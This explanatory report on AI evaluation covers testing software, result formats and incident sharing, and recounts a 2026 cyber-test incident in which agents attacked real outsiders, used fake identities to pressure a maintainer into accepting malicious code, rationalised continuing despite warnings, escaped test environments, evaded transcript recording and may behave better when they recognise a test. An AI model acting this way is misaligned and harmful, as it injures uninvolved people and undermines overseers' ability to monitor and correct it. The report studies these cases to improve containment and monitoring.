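The evaluator then writes a protocol that sets out the prompts, settings and scoring rules. The scoring rules must be the same for both models. The prompts can differ if the evaluator wants to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that works well for one may work poorly for the other. But if the tax authority plans to use one fixed prompt, the evaluator should test both models with it.

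Finding good prompts takes experiments. The guidance warns against choosing a prompt and reporting the final score on the same questions, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Suppose that an evaluator tries ten prompts on 100 questions, and that every prompt would really get 60% right. If chance affects each trial independently, the best of the ten will score about

$$0.60 + 1.54\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.675$$

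on average, where 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. The evaluator would report an improvement of more than 7 points that doesn't exist.

To prevent this, the guidance recommends using 2 to 5 questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning the prompts, and 20–30% for the final score. On a small benchmark, that leaves very few questions for the final score. For example, 15 right answers out of 25 give a score of 60%, with a Wilson interval of 41% to 77%. According to a footnote in the guidance, the percentages are only a rule of thumb and the number of questions matters more. An evaluator with 100 questions might do better to try fewer prompts and keep more questions for the final score.

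Evaluators should number each version of their code so that they can trace a score to the exact test that produced it. They should start with small runs to catch faults before a full run. They should keep the full logs of the model and any AI judge, and record the model's version, the company that served it, the version of the code and all the settings. They should also label each run as debugging, tuning or final so that colleagues don't later mistake a trial for a final result.

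Finally, the evaluator looks for faults by reading transcripts, especially of failed or strange answers. It should look for cheating, refusals and signs that the model detected the test. It should also consider whether the company serving the model has compressed it to save money or configured it badly. If the developer reports 85% on a benchmark and the evaluator gets 60%, the evaluator should investigate before attributing the gap to the model.

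### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance excludes agents, attacks on safeguards, assessments that need specialists, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether AI helps people carry out a task. It also doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret the results.

AISI's hacking test of Mythos Preview would fall almost entirely outside the scope of the Network's guidance. The model worked as an agent on purpose-built networks, and AISI had to decide what success on an undefended network meant for a defended one. The Network's members already had experience with agents, having tested them together a year before they published the guidance. Many of the practices in the guidance also apply to agents.

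The gap in guidance on interpreting results may cause newcomers more trouble, because they could follow every step and still not know what to tell the tax authority. The third part of NIST's draft covers some of what they need. Another publication, NIST AI 800-3, proposes statistical models that can distinguish differences between questions from differences between AI models. NIST tried these methods on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, and found that they often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. However, statistical methods can't determine how many wrong answers about tax are acceptable.

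### Software that lets someone else rerun a test

AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. UK AISI's *Inspect*, the documentation, gives a small example that tests whether a model can keep track of what people in a story believe. The test consists of separate parts:

| Part | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Supplies short stories with a question, such as where Hannah will look for her sweater, and the right answer |
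| Solver | Asks the model to reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its own answer |
| Scorer | Uses an AI model to compare the answer with the right one |
| Tools | None here; a test of an agent could add a web browser or a way to run code |
| Model | The tester names it when starting the test |

A second institute can use the same file to test another model by changing one option in the command. It could also keep the model and replace the scorer to see how much the score depends on the judge. To repeat the original test exactly, it would also need the same version of Inspect, the same judge and the same version of the model.

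Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, has a similar design. A "recipe" combines questions, a prompt template and a scoring rule, and a "connector" links the recipe to a model, so a tester can run the same recipe on another model by changing only the connector. Both programs come with many public benchmarks. The Network's guidance recommends such software because testers who write everything themselves make more mistakes.

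Software for running tests is only part of what an institute needs. On 18 June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, which documents the rest of its technical set-up. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes five layers:

- **Evaluate** is the testing framework itself.
- **Isolate** keeps code written by a model away from other systems, with stronger containment for riskier tests.
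- **Connect** manages requests to the companies that serve models, so that the institute can audit them and control the cost.
- **Run** gives researchers a machine, data and computing power.
- **Scale** uses supercomputers to host the largest open-weight models.

An institute can adopt one layer without the others. AISI links to the code where it is open. AISI calls the playbook a snapshot, and its advice on isolation came less than six weeks before the July 2026 incident.

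Inspect has spread beyond AISI. Apollo Research tried it for three months and then abandoned its own framework, because Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR built its evaluation platform on top of it. More than 240 people have contributed to the code, and a companion collection has over 200 ready-made evaluations. These figures come from AISI, which has reason to advertise its software. AISI also says that other governments use Inspect, but doesn't name them. Apollo and METR are competent testers that could have carried on with their own tools, so their choice is good evidence that Inspect saves work, though not that it made their results more accurate.

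### Report templates

Most people who use a test result will never open its log, so evaluators also need a good way to summarise it. The Network agreed in February 2026 that report templates help, but did not agree on how much freedom they should leave evaluators. A rigid template puts the same facts in the same place in every report. However, one designed for multiple-choice questions has no place for the number of steps an agent completed on a simulated computer network.

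Some templates cover the planning of a test. Under *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, evaluators register their plans in advance. They can still change their goals after seeing some results, but readers will know that they did.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues filled in as much of each test report as possible automatically. They compared 15 earlier templates, databases and tools, and found none that combined a reporting framework, the data from test runs and a description of the benchmark. Their cards include all three. From the same record, a card can show researchers which settings are missing and show policymakers a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

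The cards also add details that vague claims leave out. If a company announced that its model scored 99.4% on "MATH", a family of mathematics benchmarks, the card would show which benchmark the company used, which part of it, and how the company scored the answers.

Automation can't fill in information that nobody published. For the median benchmark, only 10.7% of the fields on the cards could be filled. Every result for agents lacked the description of set-up and limits that a second tester would need. The field for a link to a registered plan was always empty.

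### A record for one result

*Evaluation Cards* gets its test results from Every Eval Ever, a common format and public database that a group of researchers called the EvalEval Coalition launched in February 2026. The paper *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each run gets one file, with an optional second file for the individual questions and answers. Converters translate the logs of Inspect and two other widely used programs, so testers don't have to fill in the files by hand.

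EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* contains a result for Grok-2, an old model from xAI, on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants. Its main fields show what a minimal record looks like:

| Field | Entry | What a reader couldn't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | grok-2-1212 | Which version of Grok-2 the score describes |
| Evaluator | Arcadia Impact, third party | Whether xAI had tested its own model |
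| Source | Evaluation run | Whether someone had copied the number from a paper |
| Software | Inspect 0.3.87 | Which program to use for a repeat |
| Benchmark | GAIA | What the model had to do |
| Metric | Accuracy, from 0 to 1, higher is better | Whether a low number is good or bad |
| Score | 0.03846… | How well the model did |

These fields don't include the number of questions. Grok-2's score equals 1/26, so it could have answered one question out of 26 correctly, or ten out of 260. The Wilson interval is about 1% to 19% in the first case and 2% to 7% in the second. The format has a place for the number of questions, but on average only 30% of the records from each source include it.

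Omitting the evaluation software from a record can cause more serious problems. Published scores for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, include both 63.7 and 48.8. Batzner and colleagues attribute the gap to the use of different evaluation programs, which can differ, for instance, in whether they check the letter the model chose or the full text of the answer. A model with a score of 55 would rank above or below LLaMA depending on which score the reader found.

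Even the name of a metric may not be enough. Researchers who compress models often measure the damage with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. If *L* is the model's total prediction error on the text, they can calculate

$$e^{L/N_{\text{tokens}}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad e^{L/N_{\text{words}}}$$

and call either one "perplexity". For Llama-2-7B, the first formula gives 5.47 and the second 8.79, from exactly the same predictions. Suppose that a compressed version has a perplexity of 6.5 per token. It is worse than the original, but a reader who compares it with the original's 8.79 per word will conclude that compression improved the model.

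Records of individual answers can reveal faults that total scores don't show. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public testing project at Stanford, and compared the individual answers. On one benchmark, the original run and the repeat had used different questions despite following the same procedure, because a data-processing program had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official answers from the model Pythia were blank and had scored zero. In the repeat, Pythia gave real answers, but most were wrong. Both totals were low, so someone who saw only the totals might have thought the repeat had confirmed the original.

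Records of agent tests also need to name the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, because it can affect both cost and accuracy. On one benchmark, Claude Code cost less than another scaffold with both Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, but it made one model more accurate and the other less accurate.

### How much the database contains

By 4 May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results. Batzner and colleagues estimated that rerunning the tests would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars, so researchers can save a lot of money by reusing the results.

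The records contain much less detail than the format allows. More than 98% omit the company or service that ran the model. On average, only 23% include the temperature when each of the 31 source formats counts equally. About 71% of the runs came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and a record taken from a paper can't contain settings that the paper left out. The database's count of 22,235 models is also too high. Its list of the most tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet".

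Batzner and colleagues chose to accept incomplete records because a stricter format would have excluded most existing results. They also never overwrite a record. If someone finds a mistake, they add a correction or a retraction. Both LLaMA scores therefore stay in the database, each with its own source. This makes the collection useful for studying how people report tests, but anyone using it to choose a model still has to check which scores are comparable.

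Other formats continue to appear. In NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format*, each line of the results file needs only a problem number and a score. That is enough for an engineer comparing two runs of the same test, but an outsider would need more information. Hugging Face launched its own system for community results in the same month as Every Eval Ever. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to send a record from Every Eval Ever to Hugging Face's system. Developers at Drupal, an open-source project for building websites, have proposed using the Every Eval Ever format together with Inspect's division of tasks and scorers. If more projects reuse existing formats in this way, the number of formats will matter less, because converters can translate between those that remain.

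### Shared blind spots

Testers who share software can all miss the same fault in it, just as they can with shared questions. If all three institutes in the 2024 pilot had used the same faulty program, their mathematics scores would have matched, and comparing them would not have revealed the fault.

Inspect has had faults of this kind. UK AISI's list of repairs includes one to a function that left out some samples when reading a log, and another to stop agents' commands from bypassing transcript recording. One repair fixes the fault for every user, which is an advantage over 20 private programs that each have their own undiscovered faults. Institutes can get most of the benefits of both approaches by using shared software for routine work and occasionally checking an important result with a separate program.

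Guidance can also lead everybody to overlook the same thing. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers objected that the draft concentrates on accuracy and says too little about reliability. Suppose that two agents each complete 70% of their tasks. One always succeeds at the same 70% and always fails at the rest. The other has a 70% chance on every task. If each agent tries every task five times, the first will complete 70% of the tasks every time, while the second will do so for only

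$$0.7^5 \approx 17\%$$

of them. A company could work round the first agent's failures by giving those tasks to people, but it couldn't predict the second's. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They were promoting their own set of measurements and describe the findings as preliminary. Their objection still applies to the Network's guidance, which recommends repeated trials mainly as a way to reduce uncertainty.

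Every Eval Ever could also preserve gaps in reporting. Its form normally includes a field only if a program or publication already reports that information. This keeps the form realistic but means it usually omits useful facts until someone starts reporting them.

### Gaming

A well-known test is also easy to train for, and developers gain more by doing so as more institutes adopt it. NIST's more recent draft on AI evaluation, from August 2026, discusses Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. A passing score can then create false confidence, as Corporate Compliance Insights explains.

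NIST has also started a voluntary programme in which developers submit models for testing on unseen data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the first phase accepts only a few outside models and tasks, and NIST warned against reading too much into early results. Every developer's models are tested on the same hidden questions, but outsiders have to rely on NIST to correct any flawed questions.

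A developer could game these records by running a test ten times and submitting only the best result, even while filling in every field honestly. The completeness score in *Evaluation Cards* measures how much an evaluator reported, so a weak test can get full marks. A test plan registered in advance would make selective reporting easier to detect, but the database does not yet link to any.

### Maintenance and ageing

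Shared tools need constant maintenance because the software they depend on changes. One of the Inspect repairs fixed a feature that failed with newer versions of OpenAI's programming library. AISI now develops Inspect with another organisation, Meridian Labs, so the work doesn't depend only on one government's staff. Every Eval Ever relies more on volunteers. Batzner and colleagues recognise the free-rider problem and reward large contributions with co-authorship. This may attract researchers who want to publish, but routine work such as repairing a converter rarely earns a publication. A funder that wants these tools to last should pay for maintenance as well as new features.

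Guidance becomes outdated as new models appear. If the Network had recommended a token limit based on its July 2025 exercise, Mythos Preview would have made that advice badly wrong within nine months. The Network avoided this by giving few fixed numbers, so newcomers won't find advice on how large a token budget to use.

A UK framework for testing AI in government departments, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, is meant to change as departments adapt it to their own services and contribute what they learn. Ten national institutes would find it harder to update shared guidance this way if each had to approve every change. The institutes could agree formally on advice that goes out of date slowly, such as keeping the questions used for final testing separate from those used for tuning, and let a small technical group update token limits, lists of outdated benchmarks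 and known software faults every few months.

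## Sharing incidents, flaws and threats

Institutes can keep a list of known software faults up to date only if people report the faults they find. They also need to hear about failures unrelated to shared software, such as an agent attacking a stranger's computer during a test.

A *flaw* is a weakness that could lead to harm, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards or a test environment with an unguarded internet connection. An *incident* is an event that caused harm or came close to it. A *threat* is someone or something likely to cause harm, such as a criminal group that uses a model to break into hospitals. Whoever finds a flaw should first tell those who can repair it, and usually no one else until it is repaired. The people affected by an incident and anyone using the same set-up need to hear about it most urgently. Defenders need to know about a threat even when there is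 no flaw to repair.

Suppose a university discovers that an agent under test has logged in to a small company's server. This is *detection*. In *triage*, the university stops the run, saves the logs and works out how serious the intrusion is. It then gives *private notice* to the company, which can change its passwords, and to the model's developer. After that it sends a *warning* to other testers who use the same environment, leaving out the company's name and the agent's method. Next it completes an *analysis* of the cause and makes a *change* to how it runs its tests. The university tells the company before publishing because attackers might otherwise find the server first, and it warns other testers before completing the analysis because they could have the same accident in the meantime.

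### The incident at AISI

In July 2026, while comparing a new cyber range with an older one, AISI ran seven models 122 times in total, with internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

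| Step | What AISI did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Noticed unusual data leaving a test system | 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began |
| Triage | Stopped all the runs and isolated the machines | Within an hour of the alert |
| Private notice | Told GitHub, the website that hosted the project, and contacted others affected | GitHub before 4 August |
| Warning | Published an account of the incident | 4 August |
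| Change | Added new controls and resumed most testing | Around 1 October |
| Analysis | Published a study of the model's behaviour | 23 October |

AISI was much better at containing the incident than at detecting it. The alert came from general security monitoring, which picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Nobody was monitoring the agents' actions in real time, so an agent that used an ordinary connection might have continued for longer. AISI found the remaining cases by reviewing the transcripts. It also searched older tests for similar behaviour, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

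GitHub helped AISI remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with. AISI's post gives no dates for these notices. A few days' delay did little damage because the maintainer had already rejected the code. If the maintainer had accepted it, everyone who used the project would have needed a warning within hours.

AISI disclosed its own mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without leaving the exercise. Other agents misbehaved even with the right instructions, so the faulty prompt only partly explains the behaviour. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that this was necessary. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider this soon enough.

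On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw, in an incident involving Hugging Face. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that AISI missed this warning and that its own incident would not have happened if it had restricted internet access immediately afterwards.

He is right that closing the connection would have prevented it. But OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment, whereas AISI had opened its own on purpose, so the most obvious lesson from OpenAI's case was to strengthen containment. AISI had more relevant evidence in its own cheating study, published on the same day as OpenAI's disclosure. Four days before the first attack on an outsider, it therefore knew that agents misused internet access in tests. Better sharing between institutions would not have helped,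 because AISI already had the information.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months after the incident. By the time it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) on 1 October, it had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring evaluations while they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. The National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. A pause of that length is a setback for a body that tests models before release, which is one reason for evaluators to fix such problems before they have an incident.

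### Two analyses of the same transcripts

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counted unsanctioned actions in 9 of the model's 43 runs (21%). Another tester shouldn't expect the same rate, because the runs influenced one another. One agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

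*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the AISI study by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), tested how much evidence it would take to stop the attack. The researchers went back to the moment just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They gave the model a summary of its work so far, as testing software often does on long tasks, and let it continue on a simulated internet. They then added up to 16 clarifications to the summary that stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

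Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually said the attack would harm a real person. When they then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The model often justified its actions with poor inferences. For instance, it treated a file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which supported carrying on. They called this motivated reasoning and suspected that training had rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish a task, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this.

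Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. In 100 simulated cyber challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because its output in 89% of runs described the results from its tools as made up.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer Claude models did better because of better training or because they more often recognise a test of their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out the second explanation, since Mythos 5 considered the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs and the newer models did so far more often. If the newer models behave well because they recognise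 a test, a good result gives other evaluators no reason to relax the controls around those models.

The choice of scenario also matters a great deal. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports an Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, a hundred times the rate in AISI's 100 challenges. The two simulations measured different things, and an institute that received only one figure could badly misjudge the model. An incident report therefore needs to describe the situation as well as name the model.

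The AISI and Anthropic teams used a form of tiered disclosure, in which a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts and a larger group got versions without the sensitive details. The teams discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement on the main points is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. Each also had an interest in the outcome, because AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which can examine both the test and the model.

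### How one disclosure led to others

OpenAI's July disclosure prompted Anthropic to scan about 141,000 of its own transcripts of cyber tests. On 30 July, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had got into real computer systems, but it had missed a fourth from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that staff found the overlooked transcripts in August, about seven months after the incident, while collecting material for outside review by METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

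Other companies made disclosures in the following weeks. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an August statement from Meta about a misconfigured third-party test of its Muse Spark 1.1 model, and a September news report that a Google model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident. By mid-September it had issued notices on three incidents and nine reports of misaligned behaviour. Companies had also started to look for such incidents, so these disclosures don't prove that the incidents became more common.

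Reports from many testers are especially valuable when the problem is rare. Suppose an agent leaves the exercise in 1% of runs. The chance that a tester with 50 runs never sees it happen is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

If ten such testers share their incidents, the chance that none of them sees it falls to

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$$

Real incidents aren't spread this evenly. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments built by the same evaluation partner. For a tester that used the same partner, hearing about the first incident would have been more useful than thousands of its own runs.

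### What other evaluators could use

The published accounts describe three ways in which agents reached outside systems, and each calls for a different precaution:

| Case | How the agents got out | Most direct precaution |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | AISI had allowed internet access | Block access unless the test needs it |
| Anthropic's evaluation partner | A misconfiguration left the internet open | Check the connection before every evaluation |
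| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Models used an unknown flaw to escape | Strengthen the environment and try to break it first |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) turned these lessons into instructions. Anthropic had paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, and by 31 August it had resumed them under new practices. It asked every organisation that tests those models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. By default, the test environment should connect only to the model. Before the real test, the evaluator should confirm that the task has a solution and have the model try to escape the environment, under close supervision and without internet access. A monitor should follow each run and stop it if the agent leaves the agreed scope.

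Anthropic also recommended telling the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The second statement was false in the incidents at its partner. The models had been told that everything was simulated, and they may have explained away the evidence that it wasn't.

A newcomer could adopt most of this within a few weeks. But a clear instruction to the model is not enough alone, as the 3 attacks in 25 samples show. Australia's signals intelligence agency gives the same warning in *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November. It advises testers to limit agents' permissions, use passwords that expire quickly and practise emergency shutdowns.

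According to Järviniemi and colleagues, the monitor Anthropic ran on transcripts after the fact would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of the earlier incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Evaluators therefore also need controls that don't depend on the model's reasoning, such as a rule that blocks every connection to an unlisted address.

The public accounts leave out the maintainer's name and the details of the attack, which other evaluators don't need to secure their own tests. But they could check their own tasks against the faulty prompt, and it would reveal little to an attacker once AISI had retired the task.

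### Channels for companies

AISI and the developers chose to publish these accounts. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the incidents had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. More formal channels for sharing such information already exist.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to exchange information on flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. Fear of bad publicity and lawsuits keeps companies from disclosing such information, and sharing it within a closed group reduces that fear. If one company found a prompt that got past its safeguards, it could let the others test the prompt on their own models before anyone published it.

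The agreement is less suited to the incidents of 2026. The Forum's members are developers, but several of the incidents took place at outside evaluators, which would hear of a problem only if a member told them. To judge how well the agreement works, outsiders would need to know how many reports the members exchange and what the members change as a result. The number of reports would not be enough by itself, because a company could send many trivial reports and withhold the embarrassing ones.

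The clearinghouse for software flaws in the US executive order of June 2026 addresses a different part of the problem. If a model finds a weakness in software that thousands of banks use, someone has to tell the supplier, avoid sending it duplicate reports and decide when to warn the banks. In the AISI incident, the faults lay in the model's conduct and the design of the test, not in the open-source project, so the clearinghouse would not be the natural place to report them.

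### Duties to report incidents

Three laws require developers to report serious incidents to governments:

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
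| California's SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state government | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's Code gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer must then send updates and a final report. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, California shortens its deadline to 24 hours and requires the developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police.

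Both the EU and California protect the contents of these reports. EU officials must keep trade secrets confidential, and Californians can't obtain incident reports through public-records requests. California will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Confidentiality may make developers more candid, but other testers could wait many months for information they need within days. OpenAI's disclosure came four days before the first attack in AISI's test. A report sent 15 days after that disclosure would have arrived on 5 August, the day after AISI published its own account, and would have gone to a Californian emergency office.

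The definitions also leave out many useful cases. California's law mostly covers events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agent at AISI deceived an outsider and injured nobody, so Anthropic probably had no duty to report it under that law. The European definition of a serious incident also requires harm to have occurred, so a failed attack would often not qualify.

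Lawmakers had a reason to set a high threshold for reporting. Models break the rules of tests so often that an office that received a report for each attempt would soon stop reading them. But a system limited to serious harm provides few cases to learn from, and each is reported only after the harm is done. Aviation solved this problem by treating near misses separately.

### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

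On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place about six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US Federal Aviation Administration set up an incident reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over the programme in 1976. NASA has expertise in aviation but no power to punish pilots.

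A pilot who makes a mistake can report it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Experienced analysts read the report and may call the pilot with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details. If the hazard is urgent, they alert someone who can correct it, such as the manager of an airport with a confusing sign. The report goes into a public database, and some reports appear in a monthly newsletter, so pilots can see that people read them.

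The FAA will not fine pilots or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days and have had no other violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A pilot who fears that the FAA already knows about a mistake therefore has a strong reason to report it.

NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed who sent one. That is good evidence that people trust the system. The number of lives it has saved is harder to estimate, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. NASA also warns that the reports can't show how often a problem happens, because reporting is voluntary. A sudden rise in reports may mean that a hazard is spreading or that a newsletter has drawn attention to it. The same caution applies to the AI incidents that companies disclosed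 after July 2026.

### What cybersecurity's sharing centres achieved

Reporting a software flaw can help an attacker exploit it, a risk pilots don't face when they report a confusing sign. In this respect, computer security is a closer match for AI than aviation is.

A presidential directive in 1998 encouraged American industries to share warnings of attacks, and the next year banks and other financial firms founded one of the first information-sharing and analysis centres. A bank that finds a fraudulent email can send the centre technical signs of the attack, such as the address it came from. The centre can remove the bank's name and pass on the warning, with a label showing how widely recipients may share it. Members pay for the service, and the centre can exclude those who break its rules, which limits free-riding.

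In 2015, Congress added legal protections for companies that shared signs of an attack under a new law. The law shielded them from lawsuits over the sharing, exempted them from competition law and prevented the public from obtaining the material through freedom-of-information requests. These protections address several legal worries that AI developers also have.

The US Department of Homeland Security set up an automated system for exchanging such warnings, but the number that participants shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, according to the department's inspector general, partly because one major contributor stopped. Legal immunity made sharing less risky but didn't give companies an incentive to do it. Congress also let the law lapse for about six weeks in 2025 before renewing the protections temporarily, and companies' lawyers may be slow to rely on protections that could expire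 again.

A warning must also be useful when it arrives. An attacker can change an address within hours, so a bank that receives thousands of expired addresses gains little except extra work. AI evaluators would gain just as little from a report that "an agent misbehaved". They would know what to check if the report explained that an agent attacked outsiders after a faulty prompt made the task look impossible.

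### Where AI differs

The FAA could offer pilots immunity because the penalties they feared came from the FAA. AI developers and evaluators risk lawsuits, lost customers and lost access to models, among other things, and no single authority can remove all of these risks. A law could prevent regulators and courts from using a report against the organisation that sent it, while still letting victims sue using other evidence. It couldn't stop a developer from quietly choosing a different evaluator next time.

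A neutral host is also harder to find. AISI has the expertise but runs tests itself and depends on developers for models. A developers' association might be slow to circulate a report that embarrasses a member, and a regulator would face the same distrust that the FAA did. METR comes closest in some ways. Its agreement with Anthropic on the earlier incidents gave it wide access to transcripts for eight weeks and let Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. But METR also tests models, and it examined those incidents because Anthropic agreed to the terms. A permanent host would need a budget and a right to receive reports, neither of which a single company could withdraw.

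Anonymity would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots fly into a large airport, so removing a name and a date can hide one of them. Only a few companies have models capable of the conduct AISI saw, and a reader who knows the month and the type of test could often guess which company it was. If analysts remove enough detail to prevent this, they may also remove what other testers need.

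AI incidents leave more complete evidence than aviation mistakes. A pilot reports from memory, whereas an evaluator may have a full transcript and can replay the event with one detail changed, as AISI did with its 16 clarifications. The results of a replay go out of date quickly because the developer may replace the model within months, but a fault in the test environment can outlast several models. A confidential reporting scheme for AI can rarely hide who sent a report, so it would have to set firm limits on who sees the transcripts and what they may use them for.

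## Which institutions gain the capacity to test

A warning about a faulty test environment helps only institutions that run tests. Many other institutions contribute to AI testing by translating questions, marking answers or collecting data, while someone else runs the model. A November 2026 study by Adan and colleagues found that African researchers often did substantial work on an evaluation without getting the means to repeat it.

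### Control over the design and control over the resources

Adan and colleagues call their framework PAAI, after power, access, adequacy and independence.

*Power* has two parts, design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is control over what evaluators test and how. An institute that decides what counts as harm and how to score the answers has more design authority than one that writes tasks to fit those rules. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, money and model access needed for the test.

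*Access* covers the terms on which others supply these resources, such as how long they are available and whether the supplier can withdraw them. *Adequacy* means that the evaluation is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the AI. *Independence* is the ability to choose a test, run it, publish the results and continue without anyone else's approval.

The two kinds of power combine into four configurations:

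| Configuration | Who controls the design | Who controls the resources | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, at least partly | Others | Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans, and researchers in Spain did all the analysis |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others | Masakhane, an African research community, translated two benchmarks into six languages but tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' online services |
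| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly | Sunbird AI in Uganda designed and ran its own speech-recognition study with a foundation grant |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU's AI Office ran hacking tests in July 2025 that other institutes had designed |

The remedy depends on what each institution lacks. Masakhane would benefit from secure access to computing power and models. The hospitals in the ultrasound study lacked analysts and a say in the design. More computing power would have done little for them, because the whole study ran on one standard graphics card.

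### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched academic databases, policy reports and code repositories for AI evaluations from November 2022 to December 2025 that concerned African languages, institutions or users. They found more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three researchers separately coded every project, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

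| Configuration | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | 4 | None in one, minimal in one, not assessed in two |
| Dependent innovation | 5 | Partial in three; the other two reviewed existing work and ran no models |
| Constrained independence | 3 | High in two, partial in one |

African teams led the design of eight projects but fully controlled the resources of only two, Sunbird AI's study and SAfriSenti. SAfriSenti is a collection of more than 115,000 tweets in five Southern African languages. South African universities built it with volunteers, their own computers and paid cloud services.

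Neither needed much computing power. Sunbird used about 20 hours of processor time, which would cost $200 even at $10 an hour. A small institution can therefore be independent when its tests are cheap, but it could not run AISI's hacking tests on that budget.

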